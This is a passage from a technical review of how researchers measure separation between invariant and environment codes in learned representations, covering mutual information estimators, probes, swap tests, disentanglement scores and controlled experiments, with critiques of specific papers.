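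Whether the actual penalty is zero depends on the normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation along an unspecified axis. If both are taken over the batch, the products remain zero (treating 0/0 as 0). If they are taken within each code, (a, 0) becomes (1, −1) for positive a, (0, a) becomes (−1, 1), and their product is −2, so the penalty detects the duplication. But the longer codes (a, a, −a, −a) and (a, −a, a, −a) have zero products under both normalisations, even though their content is also identical. Domain Separation Networks would penalise all these pairs, because its penalty sums a² over the batch.

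The table compares the two penalties, with normalisation over a large batch. The features a and b are independent of each other.

| Codes | Shared content | Products between clips (CmIR) | Products between coordinates (Domain Separation Networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) and (0, a) | everything | zero | large |
| (z, 0) and (0, z² − 1) | all of the second code | zero | near zero |
| (a, 0) and (b, 0) | nothing | large | near zero |

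Mai and Han justify their penalty on the grounds that orthogonality is necessary for independence. This holds for covariances between coordinates but not for products between clips. In the last row, for example, CmIR penalises two independent codes because they use the same coordinate. The penalty measures whether the two codes point in different directions, which an encoder can achieve without removing any duplication between them.

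### Tests against known values

Researchers have tested the estimators on data whose mutual information they can calculate. In 2020, Cheng and colleagues drew pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, with correlations chosen to make the true mutual information 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 nats. They trained each estimator on 4,000 batches of 64 pairs at each value. A second version mixed the coordinates of one variable and cubed them, which makes the relation nonlinear but leaves the mutual information unchanged. MINE and two other lower bounds mostly underestimated the mutual information, and CLUB overestimated it. CLUB had the lowest bias and mean squared error.

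According to the formula for Gaussian codes, CLUB with the true conditional distribution would give 4.4 nats when the true value is 2, and 34.4 nats when it is 10. Its reported accuracy in this test therefore cannot come from a well-fitted conditional model. The network had a single hidden layer of 15 units, too few to pass on 20 independent coordinates. The resulting poor fit lowered the estimate, which happened to offset the bound's overestimate. A better model would have made the estimate less accurate but more reliable as an upper bound.

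Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, explained why critic-based estimates can be so noisy. Let r be the probability of a pair under the true joint distribution divided by its probability under shuffling. Averaged over shuffled pairs, r is 1, but a few rare pairs with enormous ratios contribute most of that average, and a small batch usually contains none of them. The variance of r is at least e^I − 1, where I is the true mutual information in nats. Averaging over n shuffled pairs leaves a variance of at least

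(e^I − 1)/n.

This bound applies even with a perfect critic. It holds at any batch size for NWJ, a close relative of MINE that omits the logarithm, and in the limit of large batches for MINE. With 64 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.3 nats when the true mutual information is 2 nats, and at least 18.6 nats when it is 10.

The bound approaches zero as the mutual information does, so noise is likely to be worst early in training, when the codes may contain much of the same information. Late in training, the greater concern is that the critic misses some of the dependence between them.

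InfoNCE, a bound that scores each true pair against the other pairs in its batch, has low variance but can never exceed log n for a batch of n pairs, or 4.2 nats when n is 64. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the critic's largest and smallest values in MINE's average over shuffled pairs. It had nearly a hundredth of NWJ's variance at similar bias, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

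Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators obey basic rules of mutual information on images of digits and objects. One variable was an image and the other its top few rows. With two independent images and the top rows of both, the mutual information should be twice that for one image. The critic-based estimates doubled only when very few rows were visible. With more rows, the ratio of the two-image estimate to the one-image estimate fell towards 1, as if the second image added no information. An estimator built on generative models passed this test but did not give zero for independent variables. They concluded that success with these estimators may have little to do with optimising mutual information.

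More recent work shows that critics can be accurate under narrower conditions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, set out a protocol with three main steps:

1. Train the critic, stop where the estimate on held-out data peaks, and report the training estimate from that point.
2. Repeat this with larger critics until the estimate stops rising.
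3. Split the data into 1, 2, 3 and up to 10 equal parts, estimate each part separately, and extrapolate to unlimited data. If the estimates do not follow a straight line, report failure.

Abdelaleem and colleagues used random networks to turn 10 hidden variables into pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. Their protocol recovered nearly the correct value from only 256 pairs. On 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images that shared only the digit's identity, it estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3.

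The estimate's accuracy depended mainly on the number of hidden variables. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 variables, the estimator recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 pairs. With 500 variables, each carried 0.008 bits, and the estimate stayed far below the true value whatever the critic's size. A critic could therefore miss duplicated content that an encoder spreads thinly over many coordinates. The protocol is also too slow to run inside a training loop, since the third step alone requires 55 fits for each critic size, so it is better suited to checking finished codes.

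### Comparisons of estimators as penalties

An inaccurate estimator could still be a useful penalty, so Cheng and colleagues also compared estimators by using them as penalties in training. One of their systems split images into a content code and a domain code and minimised the mutual information between them, without a reconstruction term. It learned from labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled digits on photographic backgrounds, then classified the unlabelled ones. Accuracy was 94.6% with the sampled version of CLUB, 88.4% with MINE, 85.5% with InfoNCE and 83.3% with NWJ. Two other upper bounds reached only about 76%, so an upper bound is not necessarily a good penalty.

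Cheng and colleagues' other experiment gives a reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of estimation quality. It penalised the information that a code kept about an image of a digit. The true conditional distribution was known, so they could compare exact CLUB with the fitted version. Models trained with the exact version misclassified 1.12% of images, and those trained with the fitted version misclassified 1.10%. With the sampled forms of the two estimators, the error rates were 1.10% and 1.06%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness helped the model generalise. Neither experiment measured how much information the codes still shared at the end.

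The newest direct comparison comes from *FairEnc*, a system that detects glaucoma from retinal images and clinical notes. Elhabebe and colleagues penalised the information that image features carry about a patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language. Their own estimator learns a dictionary of 64 typical feature vectors, assigns each image to them in proportions that depend on distance, and measures how much those proportions differ between groups of patients. They compared it with CLUB over three random seeds, using two measures of how unequally the system treats the groups.

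| | CLUB | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rate of positive predictions (points) | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Difference in error rates (points) | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 8.7 ± 2.4 |
| Area under the ROC curve (%) | 73.1 ± 1.2 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |

The dictionary did better on average, but the spreads overlap on every measure. The results were also sensitive to the penalty weight. With the dictionary, the difference in positive predictions was 10.7 points at a weight of 0.5, 5.1 at 1 and 10.3 at 10. These changes are larger than the gap between the estimators, and the comparison used a weight of 1, which was the dictionary's best.

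The result also fits poorly with the case against lower bounds, because the estimator that outperformed CLUB is itself a lower bound. The dictionary proportions depend on the patient's group only through the image features, so with unlimited data they cannot contain more information about the group than the features do. Features can still differ between groups in ways that leave the proportions unchanged.

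### What new classifiers recover

If an encoder has only learned to evade its adversary, a new classifier trained on the finished output should recover the information. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six methods for removing private attributes from data. The methods altered motion-sensor recordings to hide a person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognisable. After training the methods, the researchers trained a new classifier on altered recordings labelled with their true attributes. They scored classifiers by normalised accuracy gain, which rises with accuracy.

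| Attribute | Score of the training adversary | Score of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0–18% | 56–66% |
| Identity | 0–7% | 31–50% |

One method scored 0.0% on both attributes against its own adversary, but 64% and 50% against the new classifier. The new classifier has an advantage because its data stay fixed, whereas the encoder kept changing the data in response to the adversary. During training, the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights.

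Even a linear model can recover information that an adversary fails to detect. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), an adversary's predictions of the unwanted attributes became less accurate during training, but a separate logistic regression still recovered considerable information about those attributes from the code. Elazar and Goldberg had reported the same kind of failure earlier. In the 2026 paper, stronger adversarial training did reduce the recovered information in most cases.

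*TrustCLIP* (2026) reports a more favourable result for image features protected against reconstruction. Two kinds of decoder not used in training both failed to reconstruct the images. The paper correctly argues that removing information from the features must hinder every decoder, but a decoder can also fail when the information is still there in a form it was not trained to decode. One of the two decoders was trained only on unprotected features, so its failure is weak evidence of what a decoder trained on the protected features could recover.

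Measured leakage can depend heavily on the choice of attack in a related problem, where an attacker reconstructs training images from a trained classifier. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), simple adjustments to standard attacks increased the measured leakage of face images by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increases were among the defences with the strongest reported privacy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that recent defences blocked reconstruction without lowering the dependence measured by HSIC.

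## Tests of the measures used to judge separation

Two codes may not be separate even when the penalty is near zero, so researchers also examine the codes after training. They train probes on them, swap them between inputs, estimate their mutual information with the label and the environment, or compute a disentanglement score. Each of these measures can give a good result even when the split is degenerate.

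### Probes for label and environment

A probe is a new classifier or regressor trained on a frozen code. Researchers usually consider separation successful if probes can predict the label from the invariant code Z but not from the environment code U, and the environment from U but not from Z. The two-bit example of shape S and colour N shows how reliable this criterion is. The table gives the accuracy of the best possible probe on the two training environments combined, calculated from the example's probabilities. Chance is 50% in every column.

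| Invariant code Z | Environment code U | Label from Z | Label from U | Environment from Z | Environment from U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | N | 75% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| S | S xor N | 75% | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| constant | S and N | 50% | 85% | 50% | 52.5% |
| S and N | constant | 85% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| N | S xor N | 85% | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |

The last row fits the pattern best, although its predictor uses only colour and gets 10% accuracy in the test environment. The true split, in the first row, looks like a failure because U predicts the label better than Z does. U does better because it contains colour, which the method should move out of Z because it predicts the label in training.

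The environment probes stay near chance because the environments differ mainly in how often colour matches the label. These probes test whether the code is independent of the environment, and a code containing only colour would pass. Testing conditional invariance requires comparing the relation between code and label across environments, which changes for colour but not for shape.

Probes for the features themselves also need the right baseline, because shape alone predicts colour 67.5% of the time in training. An evaluation should either compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy achievable from the causal feature alone, or use data in which the two features are independent.

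High accuracy on the intended target shows little about what else a code contains. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) make this point in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* about models that explain their decisions through named concepts. Researchers usually check how well such a model's concepts match human annotations, but this check does not detect information leaking from one concept into another.

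### CmIR's probes

Mai and Han probed both codes of their sentiment system, CmIR, on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of more than 22,000 video clips with sentiment scores from −3 to 3. CmIR's environments are levels of artificial noise, so one probe predicted the noise level and another predicted the sentiment.

| Code | Squared error on noise level | Accuracy, positive or negative | Correlation with sentiment score |
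|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 2.04 | 87.8% | 0.793 |
| Environment | 0.87 | 62.8% | 0.001 |

Mai and Han conclude that the probes confirm the separation. They note that 62.8% is the accuracy of always guessing "positive". Always guessing "positive" would also give the F1 score they report for the environment code, 48.5, if F1 is averaged over the two classes weighted by class size.

The error of 2.04 also has to be compared with a baseline. On this dataset, CmIR uses five noisy environments with levels 1 to 5. If the levels are equally common, always guessing 3 gives a mean squared error of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The probe on the invariant code did no better than this, while the probe on the environment code explained 57% of the variance.

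However, CmIR's invariance penalty also uses the clean features, which amount to level 0. If the probe's data included them, the best constant guess would be 2.5, with an error of 2.92. The environment code would then explain 70% of the variance in noise level and the invariant code 30%, which would be leakage. Mai and Han do not specify which levels they included. Levels 1 to 5 seem more likely, because the paper numbers its environments from 1 and a probe with nothing to learn from would typically have an error just above 2 on those levels.

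All five sentiment figures in the invariant code's row are identical to CmIR's main results on the dataset, so they add no evidence. The 87.8% is the accuracy of the system itself. It shows that the prediction loss worked, but the code could also contain spurious features.

The result for the environment code raises a problem for the method. Mai and Han's motivating example is a model that relies on smiles. If smiles go with positive sentiment in these clips and training had moved them into the environment code, that code should predict sentiment better than a constant guess. Since it does not, there are three main possibilities:

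- The smile is still in the invariant code.
- Neither code contains it.
- The environment code contains it only in combination with the invariant code, as S xor N contains colour.

None of these is the intended split. Mai and Han did not probe for smiles, so their results cannot decide between the three.

If the probes covered levels 1 to 5, they show that the environment code is sensitive to the amount of simulated noise and the invariant code is not. They give no evidence about speakers, lighting or cameras, because none of these defined an environment. They also do not show that the penalties caused the difference. Testing that would require running the same probes on a network trained without the penalties.

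### Swap tests

A swap test decodes the invariant code of one input with the environment code of another and checks which code determines each property of the output. In *Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination via Leakage Filtering* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018), the first code holds "content", such as which digit an image shows, and the second holds "style", such as the digit's slant. The paper uses two kinds of swap to detect content leaking into the style code and style leaking into the content code.

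- **Same class.** Combining one image's content with another's style should reproduce the second image exactly, because the two share their content. Any difference suggests that style has leaked into the content code.
- **Different classes.** The result should belong to the class of the image that supplied the content. If it resembles the other class, content has leaked into the style code.

Ridgeway and Mozer turned both checks into training losses, a method they called leakage filtering. The losses train the decoder and the style encoder but leave the content encoder fixed. The decoder can therefore learn to ignore leaked information that is still in the codes. A successful swap shows how one decoder uses the codes, but a different network trained on the same codes might still use the leaked information.

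They also trained a new classifier entirely on recombined digits and tested it on real ones. The classifier assigned a higher average probability to the correct digit when its training images came from leakage filtering than when they came from an adversarial method that removes content from the style code. Both methods did better than a model with neither. This test measures whether recombined images are realistic and varied enough to learn from, and they can be even if the codes overlap.

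The choice of pairs also affects what a swap test can detect. Suppose the first image, which supplies Z, has shape 1 and colour 1, written (1,1). The table shows the decoded image for three choices of the second image, which supplies U. Each column heading gives Z and then U.

| Second image | Correct result | S; S xor N | constant; S and N | S and N; constant | N; S xor N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
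| (1,0), other colour | (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| (0,1), other shape | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| (0,0), both differ | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) |

If the images differ only in colour, two of the four degenerate splits pass. If they differ in both features, all four fail, but three give the same wrong image, so the other pairs are needed to tell those three apart.

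### Mutual information as a reported result

Some papers report estimates of how much information a code Z holds about the environment, I(Z;E), and about the label, I(Z;Y), as evidence of separation. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for IGDPR, a system that generates extra training data for industrial prediction tasks. IGDPR learns a single code with a reconstruction loss and a penalty on differences in prediction loss between environments. A diffusion model then generates new codes, which a decoder turns into data. The table shows the estimates for simulated jet-engine data with six operating conditions.

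| Representation | Information about environment | Information about label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary latent diffusion | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| IGDPR | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that IGDPR removes spurious information about the environment while "preserving and amplifying predictive signals". Encoding cannot amplify these signals, because the data-processing inequality implies that a code Z computed from X satisfies I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). If the mutual information between the raw inputs and the label were only 0.22, no encoder could reach 0.66 on the same data.

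One explanation is that the estimator missed most of the label information in the raw inputs, which are windows of 30 time steps. Another is that the rows describe different data, because IGDPR steers its generated samples towards chosen labels. Cao and colleagues used the same neural estimator throughout to make the results comparable, but its bias can differ between raw inputs and 16-dimensional codes.

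An encoder can discard information, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.28 is possible. But if the estimator missed label information in one representation, it could also have missed environment information in another. Even if I(Z;E) were exactly zero, that would not establish conditional invariance, as the colour code shows.

### Scores for single coordinates

DCI, the mutual information gap (MIG) and SAP are scores for codes in which each coordinate should represent one factor. All three require the true value of every factor, so researchers mostly use them on synthetic data.

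MIG finds the two coordinates that share the most information with a factor and computes

[ I(best coordinate; factor) − I(second-best coordinate; factor) ] / H(factor),

then averages over factors. If one coordinate is S and another is N, the gap in the first training environment is (1 − 0.12)/1 = 0.88 for each factor.

Separated attribute predictability (SAP) is based on how much better the best single coordinate predicts a factor than the second-best does. In the same example, the shape coordinate predicts shape with 100% accuracy and the colour coordinate with 70%, a difference of 30 points.

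DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A regressor predicts each factor from all the coordinates and gives each coordinate an importance. If Pᵢₖ is the share of coordinate i's importance that belongs to factor k, and there are K factors, the coordinate's disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ · log_K Pᵢₖ.

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for predicting only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness is calculated the same way for each factor, so it is 1 if only one coordinate matters for predicting the factor and 0 if all coordinates matter equally. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors from the coordinates.

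These scores suit a two-block split poorly because they do not depend on which block each coordinate is in. If Z contains both S and N, and U is constant, the coordinates are the same as in the true split, so all three scores are the same. Treating each block as one variable makes MIG a worse measure. The split with everything in Z then scores a perfect 1, because Z has all the information about both factors and U has none, while the true split still scores 0.88.

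The scores also penalise harmless differences within a block. If Z stores the shape in two identical coordinates, the MIG for shape is zero. If Z contains two causal factors rotated by 45° and U contains a third, environment-specific factor, each coordinate of Z has a DCI disentanglement of only 1 − log₃ 2, or 0.37. Yet the blocks are perfectly separate, and the block-identifiability theorems allow this kind of mixing.

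Correlated factors make the scores harder to compare. With the same encoder, the codes S and N have a MIG of 0.88 when shape and colour agree 70% of the time, but 0.47 when they agree 90% of the time. Their SAP falls from 30 points to 10. DCI stays at 1 for these exact codes, because colour doesn't improve the regressor's predictions once the shape is known. But if Z records the shape with errors, colour helps to correct them, and the regressor gives importance to both coordinates.

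Locatello and colleagues compared measures of separation across more than 12,000 trained models and seven datasets. Most of the measures correlated with one another, but how strongly varied between datasets. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models on data with correlated factors and found that the learned codes reproduced the correlations. A low score on such data can therefore reflect the correlation in the data, a code that mixes the factors, or both.

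Interventions can distinguish between these causes. Marconato and colleagues define separation by fixing the causal factors, forcing the others to new values and measuring how much the distribution of Z changes. Their measure, EMPIDA, takes the largest change over the forced values and averages it over the fixed ones. Suppose shape and colour are both effects of the label, so setting one does not alter the other. If Z is the shape, forcing the colour does not change the distribution of Z, and the measure is zero. If Z contains both, forcing the colour to red raises the share of Z values that encode red from 50% to 100%.

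This test gives the right answer for correlated factors because it breaks the correlation between them. But a constant Z also scores zero, and the test does not check whether U contains the causal factor. Running it requires a way to set the factors, such as a simulator.

### An audit of codes that match a Gaussian

*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026) examined another common check. Some generative models split an image into a content code (Z here) and a style code (U here). Researchers train U to follow a standard Gaussian distribution over the whole dataset so that they can generate new images with random styles. They often take a good match to the Gaussian as evidence that U contains no information about the class.

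Bach and colleagues prove that this inference is invalid, because U can be exactly Gaussian and still determine the class completely. They divide the space of a Gaussian variable U into K regions of equal probability and define the class as the region in which U falls. With two classes, the class could be the sign of the first coordinate of U. With ten, U would hold 3.32 bits about the class, the maximum possible. They present this as a worst case and do not suggest that trained networks produce such regions. The proof applies to every measure that depends only on the overall distribution of U.

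The main theorem breaks down the mismatch between the codes seen in training and those used to generate images. To generate an image of class y, the model draws Z from a prior p(Z | y) and U independently from a prior p(U). If q is the distribution of codes from real images and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over equally common classes is

E_y KL( q(Z,U | y) ‖ p(Z | y) p(U) ) = I(Z;U | Y) + E_y KL( q(Z | y) ‖ p(Z | y) ) + I(U;Y) + KL( q(U) ‖ p(U) ).

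The terms on the right measure, in order:

- dependence between the codes within a class;
- mismatch between the content code and its prior;
- information about the class in the style code;
- mismatch between the style code's overall distribution and its prior.

None of the four terms can be negative, so the mismatch is zero only if all four are. Matching U to a Gaussian addresses only the last term. The decoder cannot increase the mismatch, but it may be insensitive to some of it, so Bach and colleagues also tested trained decoders.

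The third term indicates a fault only if U should be independent of the class. In the running example, U contains 0.53 bits of information about the label in the first environment even under the true split, because colour correlates with the label.

Bach and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten digits from MNIST. They used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between the distribution of U and a Gaussian, then trained a linear probe to recover the digit, a task where chance accuracy is 10%.

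| Model | Distance from Gaussian | Digit recovered by probe |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.0002 | 87.4% |
| WAE-MMD | 0.0576 | 93.0% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.0002 | 73.9% |
| FactorVAE | 0.0009 | 75.9% |
| F-CS-WAE | 0.0013 | 100.0% |
| F-CS-WAE, each class matched to a Gaussian | 0.0015 | 42.6% |

The first four models have only one code, which has to contain the digit to reconstruct the image, so their results are not failures of separation. They do show that a code can be close to Gaussian and still identify the class. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE penalise dependence between coordinates, but the code as a whole still identified the digit.

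F-CS-WAE, the audit's case study, has two codes, one for content and one for style. Its content code gave 99.15% clustering accuracy, and its reconstructions were almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.983 out of 1. But when Bach and colleagues requested a digit and drew the style from the Gaussian, a separate classifier that was 99.4% accurate on real digits recognised the requested digit only 16% of the time. Most of the generated images were legible digits of the wrong class, often an 8.

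Neither of the good results shows whether the style code, U, contains class information. Clustering accuracy uses only Z, and reconstruction combines two codes from the same image, so a decoder that gets the digit from U still does well. In a swap test, Bach and colleagues combined Z from one image with U from an image of a different digit, and the output showed the second image's digit 96.5% of the time.

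A possible objection is that the decoder had never seen such combinations in training. Codes swapped between different digits were 2.1 times as far from the training pairs as codes from a single image, while codes swapped within a digit were 1.2 times as far. Bach and colleagues therefore moved the style code gradually from one digit's style to another's. The identity of the result changed about 38% of the way along, when the pair was still closer to the training data than a full swap. They acknowledge that this weakens the objection but does not remove it.

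The audit also shows that other measures can miss leakage. A weak penalty on each class's style distribution reduced the average distance between class means from 6.21 to 2.12, yet the probe still recovered the digit 99.3% of the time. Two-dimensional plots of the style code showed clear clusters for only two of the five unmodified models. Mai and Han use this kind of plot as evidence for CmIR. HSIC with a fixed kernel width stayed nearly constant across models with very different probe results.

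Four methods of removing class information from U reduced probe accuracy to between 21% and 46%, and gradient reversal reduced it most. None of the four reduced the measured dependence between the codes within a class. A method that targeted this dependence reduced the measure from 0.0037 to 0.0016, but the probe still recovered the digit 40% of the time. A single "disentanglement" score would not show whether a method had removed class information or reduced the dependence within a class.

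Generated images can also improve while the leak remains. Without retraining F-CS-WAE, Bach and colleagues drew the style from a separate Gaussian for each class, which raised the share of images showing the correct digit from 16% to 97%. The encoder hadn't changed, so the digit could still be identified from its style code. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, the same change gave only 41%, while reusing style codes from real images of the requested class gave 88%.

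Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting, although five runs reproduced the main generation results. F-CS-WAE does not use environments, and its basic form does not penalize dependence between its codes. The audit therefore provides strong evidence about the measures but little about how often three-penalty systems leak.

### A protocol for detecting degenerate splits

Probes are most informative on data in which the causal and environment-specific features vary independently. The table gives the best possible accuracy for the two-bit example when every combination of shape and colour is equally common. It adds two splits, one that duplicates the shape and one that loses the colour.

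| Z | U | Shape from Z | Colour from Z | Shape from U | Colour from U | Colour from Z and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | N | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| S | S xor N | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| constant | S and N | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S and N | constant | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| N | S xor N | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| S | S and N | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
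| S | constant | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every row is different, so five probes are enough to identify each split. The last column distinguishes a colour that U stores in reversed form for some shapes from a colour that neither code contains. Real codes have many coordinates and real probes are imperfect, so a fuller protocol needs further steps:

1. **Balance the evaluation data.** Collect or generate inputs in which the suspected spurious feature is independent of the causal one. Keep aside at least one environment where their usual correlation is reversed.
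2. **Train new probes on the frozen codes.** Use linear and nonlinear probes of several sizes, and compare them with a constant guess and with probes on the raw input. This detects an empty invariant code, a code that holds the whole input, and duplicated content.
3. **Test whether U has a fixed meaning.** Train a probe for the environment-specific feature on inputs with some values of the causal feature, then test it on inputs with others. If U stores a car's viewpoint normally for one type of car and mirrored for another, the probe will fail on the second type.
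4. **Swap codes between inputs that differ in both features.** Score the results with a classifier trained only on real data. Include swaps within a class to check whether the decoder can handle new combinations at all.
5. **Compare the relation between Z and the label across environments, including the new one.** This can detect spurious features that cancel in training, such as the sum of border and background brightness, if the new environment changes them in a different way. It can also detect a code that identifies each training environment and applies a separate rule to it. Accuracy in the new environment is only indirect evidence of separation, because a predictor can ignore spurious content that is still in the code.
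6. **Standardise the codes before measuring distances.** This prevents an encoder from appearing invariant merely because it has shrunk its output.
7. **Repeat the tests on a network trained without the penalties.** Use several random seeds for both networks, since the unpenalised one may already give the same results.

Applying the protocol to CmIR would require annotators to label smiles and select clips in which smiling is equally common at every level of sentiment. If a probe could then recover smiles from the invariant code, CmIR would have failed on the example used to motivate it, regardless of the error on simulated noise.

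## Controlled experiments on data with known factors

Researchers who generate their own data know every factor without annotation, so they can check whether a code is empty, duplicates another code or encodes the wrong feature. The earliest of these experiments dealt with the shortcut problem, where one code encodes the whole input.

### The ignored code

*Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) used images grouped by class, such as photographs grouped by person. Z was meant to hold the class and U everything else, such as pose and lighting. The decoder had to rebuild an image from its own U and the Z of any image in the same class. It could do this without using Z, because U could describe the whole image.

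Their remedy was a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images of a class from generated ones. During training they combined U from one image with Z from an image of another class, and the discriminator judged whether the result looked like a real member of that other class. A decoder that ignored Z would draw the wrong class and be caught. Afterwards they trained new classifiers on each code to predict the class or its attributes:

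| Test error | From U | From Z | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game characters | 59.8% | 5.2% | 60.7% |
| Toys not seen in training | 79.9% | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| Faces | 96.4% | 0.08% | 96.4% |

The classifiers were new and had a hidden layer, so this is good evidence that U contained little about the class. But Mathieu and colleagues did not test Z for pose, and they could have obtained the same figures even if Z had held the entire image. The evidence for the discriminator is weaker. They report that separation failed without it but give no numbers, and they say that the ignored code was U, although their analysis had warned that Z might be ignored.

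Szabó and colleagues studied how this shortcut depends on the size of U. They rendered about 3,000 types of car from 24 viewpoints on a white background and gave Z 1,024 dimensions and U either 2, 16 or 128. With reconstruction alone, swapped images got worse as U grew, because U encoded information about the car as well as the viewpoint. With a discriminator added, the images were equally good at all three sizes of U.

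They also checked whether images with similar U codes showed the same viewpoint. Surplus content changes the distances between codes, so this check can expose content that a probe would miss, since a probe can learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates. Without the discriminator, the result depended heavily on the size of U. They did not measure how well U predicted the type of car, which would have tested for surplus content directly.

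A small U blocks the shortcut, but finding the right size takes trial and error. A small U does not resolve the reference ambiguity, because a mirrored angle takes as much room to encode as the true one. Mirrored viewpoints appeared only when the cars had random photographs as backgrounds, and even then most cars faced the right way.

*Learning Disentangled Representations with Reference-Based Variational Autoencoders* (Ruiz, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) addresses the opposite collapse, in which Z holds everything. The data were 150,000 faces with unlabelled expressions and a reference set of 10,000 neutral faces. U was meant to hold the expression and Z the rest. For neutral faces, the decoder received one fixed vector in place of U, so Z had to describe everything about them except expression. But nothing stopped Z from also describing the other faces' expressions, in which case the decoder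 could ignore U.

To prevent this, they generated images from random codes and required the encoder to recover both codes from each image. If the decoder ignored U, the encoder could not recover it. Linear classifiers then predicted one of seven equally common expressions, for which chance is 14.3%:

| Accuracy | Standard training | With code recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Expression from U | 39.2% | 42.2% |
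| Expression from Z | 34.9% | 33.5% |

Under standard training, U was barely better than the code of the best model trained without a reference set, at 39.0%. Code recovery made U more useful but removed little information from Z. Ruiz and colleagues conclude from the gap between the codes that Z mainly holds the common factors, yet Z still predicts expression at more than twice the chance rate. Some of that accuracy may come legitimately from the common factors, because expression can correlate with age or pose in uncontrolled photographs.

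A second test used digits whose colour, size and stroke width were changed at random. The average error in predicting these properties was 0.060 from U and 0.189 from Z with code recovery. The error of a constant guess is not reported, so it is unclear whether 0.189 indicates any leakage.

Later methods build environment labels, which these systems lacked, into the assumed distributions of the codes. Some also reconstruct the input from Z alone. But in the 2026 audit by Bach and colleagues, the decoder still used the shortcut, taking the digit from the style code in nearly every swap.

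### The Variational Invariant Autoencoder

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, use environment labels but no class labels. They therefore cannot require invariance conditional on class, and instead require independence from the environment. Their Variational Invariant Autoencoder (VIAE) has one encoder for Z, a separate encoder for U in each environment, and a decoder that does not take the environment as input. The prior for Z is the same Gaussian in every environment, while the prior for U has a different centre in each.

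The training loss penalizes each code for departing from its prior, and the average penalty is at least the information the code holds about the image beyond what the prior already supplies. With two equally common environments, recording the environment in Z adds about 0.69 nats to the penalty, but recording it in U adds nothing, because U's prior already identifies the environment. Recording the digit adds the same amount in either code. The objective therefore discourages the encoder from storing the environment in Z, but it doesn't favor storing the digit in Z over U unless U is too small to hold it.

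Norman and Meir tested VIAE on handwritten digits. In one dataset, a white square sat in the top-left corner in one environment and the bottom-right in the other. In another, the digits were red or green. They trained the model ten times and fitted linear probes:

| Accuracy | Squares | Colours | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit from Z | 84.5% | 83.2% | 10% |
| Digit from U | 36.2% | 34.5% | 10% |
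| Environment from Z | 55.6% | 58.3% | 50% |
| Environment from U | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Squares and colours were assigned independently of the digit, so correlation cannot explain why U predicts digits at over three times chance. Digit information has leaked into U, which the equal penalties allow. Norman and Meir describe the environment accuracies from Z as near random. These accuracies are low, but the standard error over ten runs is only about 2 points, so Z probably retains some trace of the environment. A linear probe would also miss a difference between environments in the spread of Z if the averages were equal.

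The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence that U captures information from the image. Each environment has its own encoder for U, and an encoder that ignored the image and returned its prior would also score 100% if the centres were far enough apart. The result shows only that U contains the environment's label, which the researchers supplied. That label is all the decoder needs here to draw the right square or colour, but it would not be enough to reproduce the lighting in images from a hospital where the lighting varies.

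The model could also convert digits from one environment to another. For images from a new environment, Norman and Meir averaged the outputs of the existing U encoders. They report that this worked reasonably well for squares in new corners but failed for blue digits, because no training image contained any blue. They show examples but give no scores.

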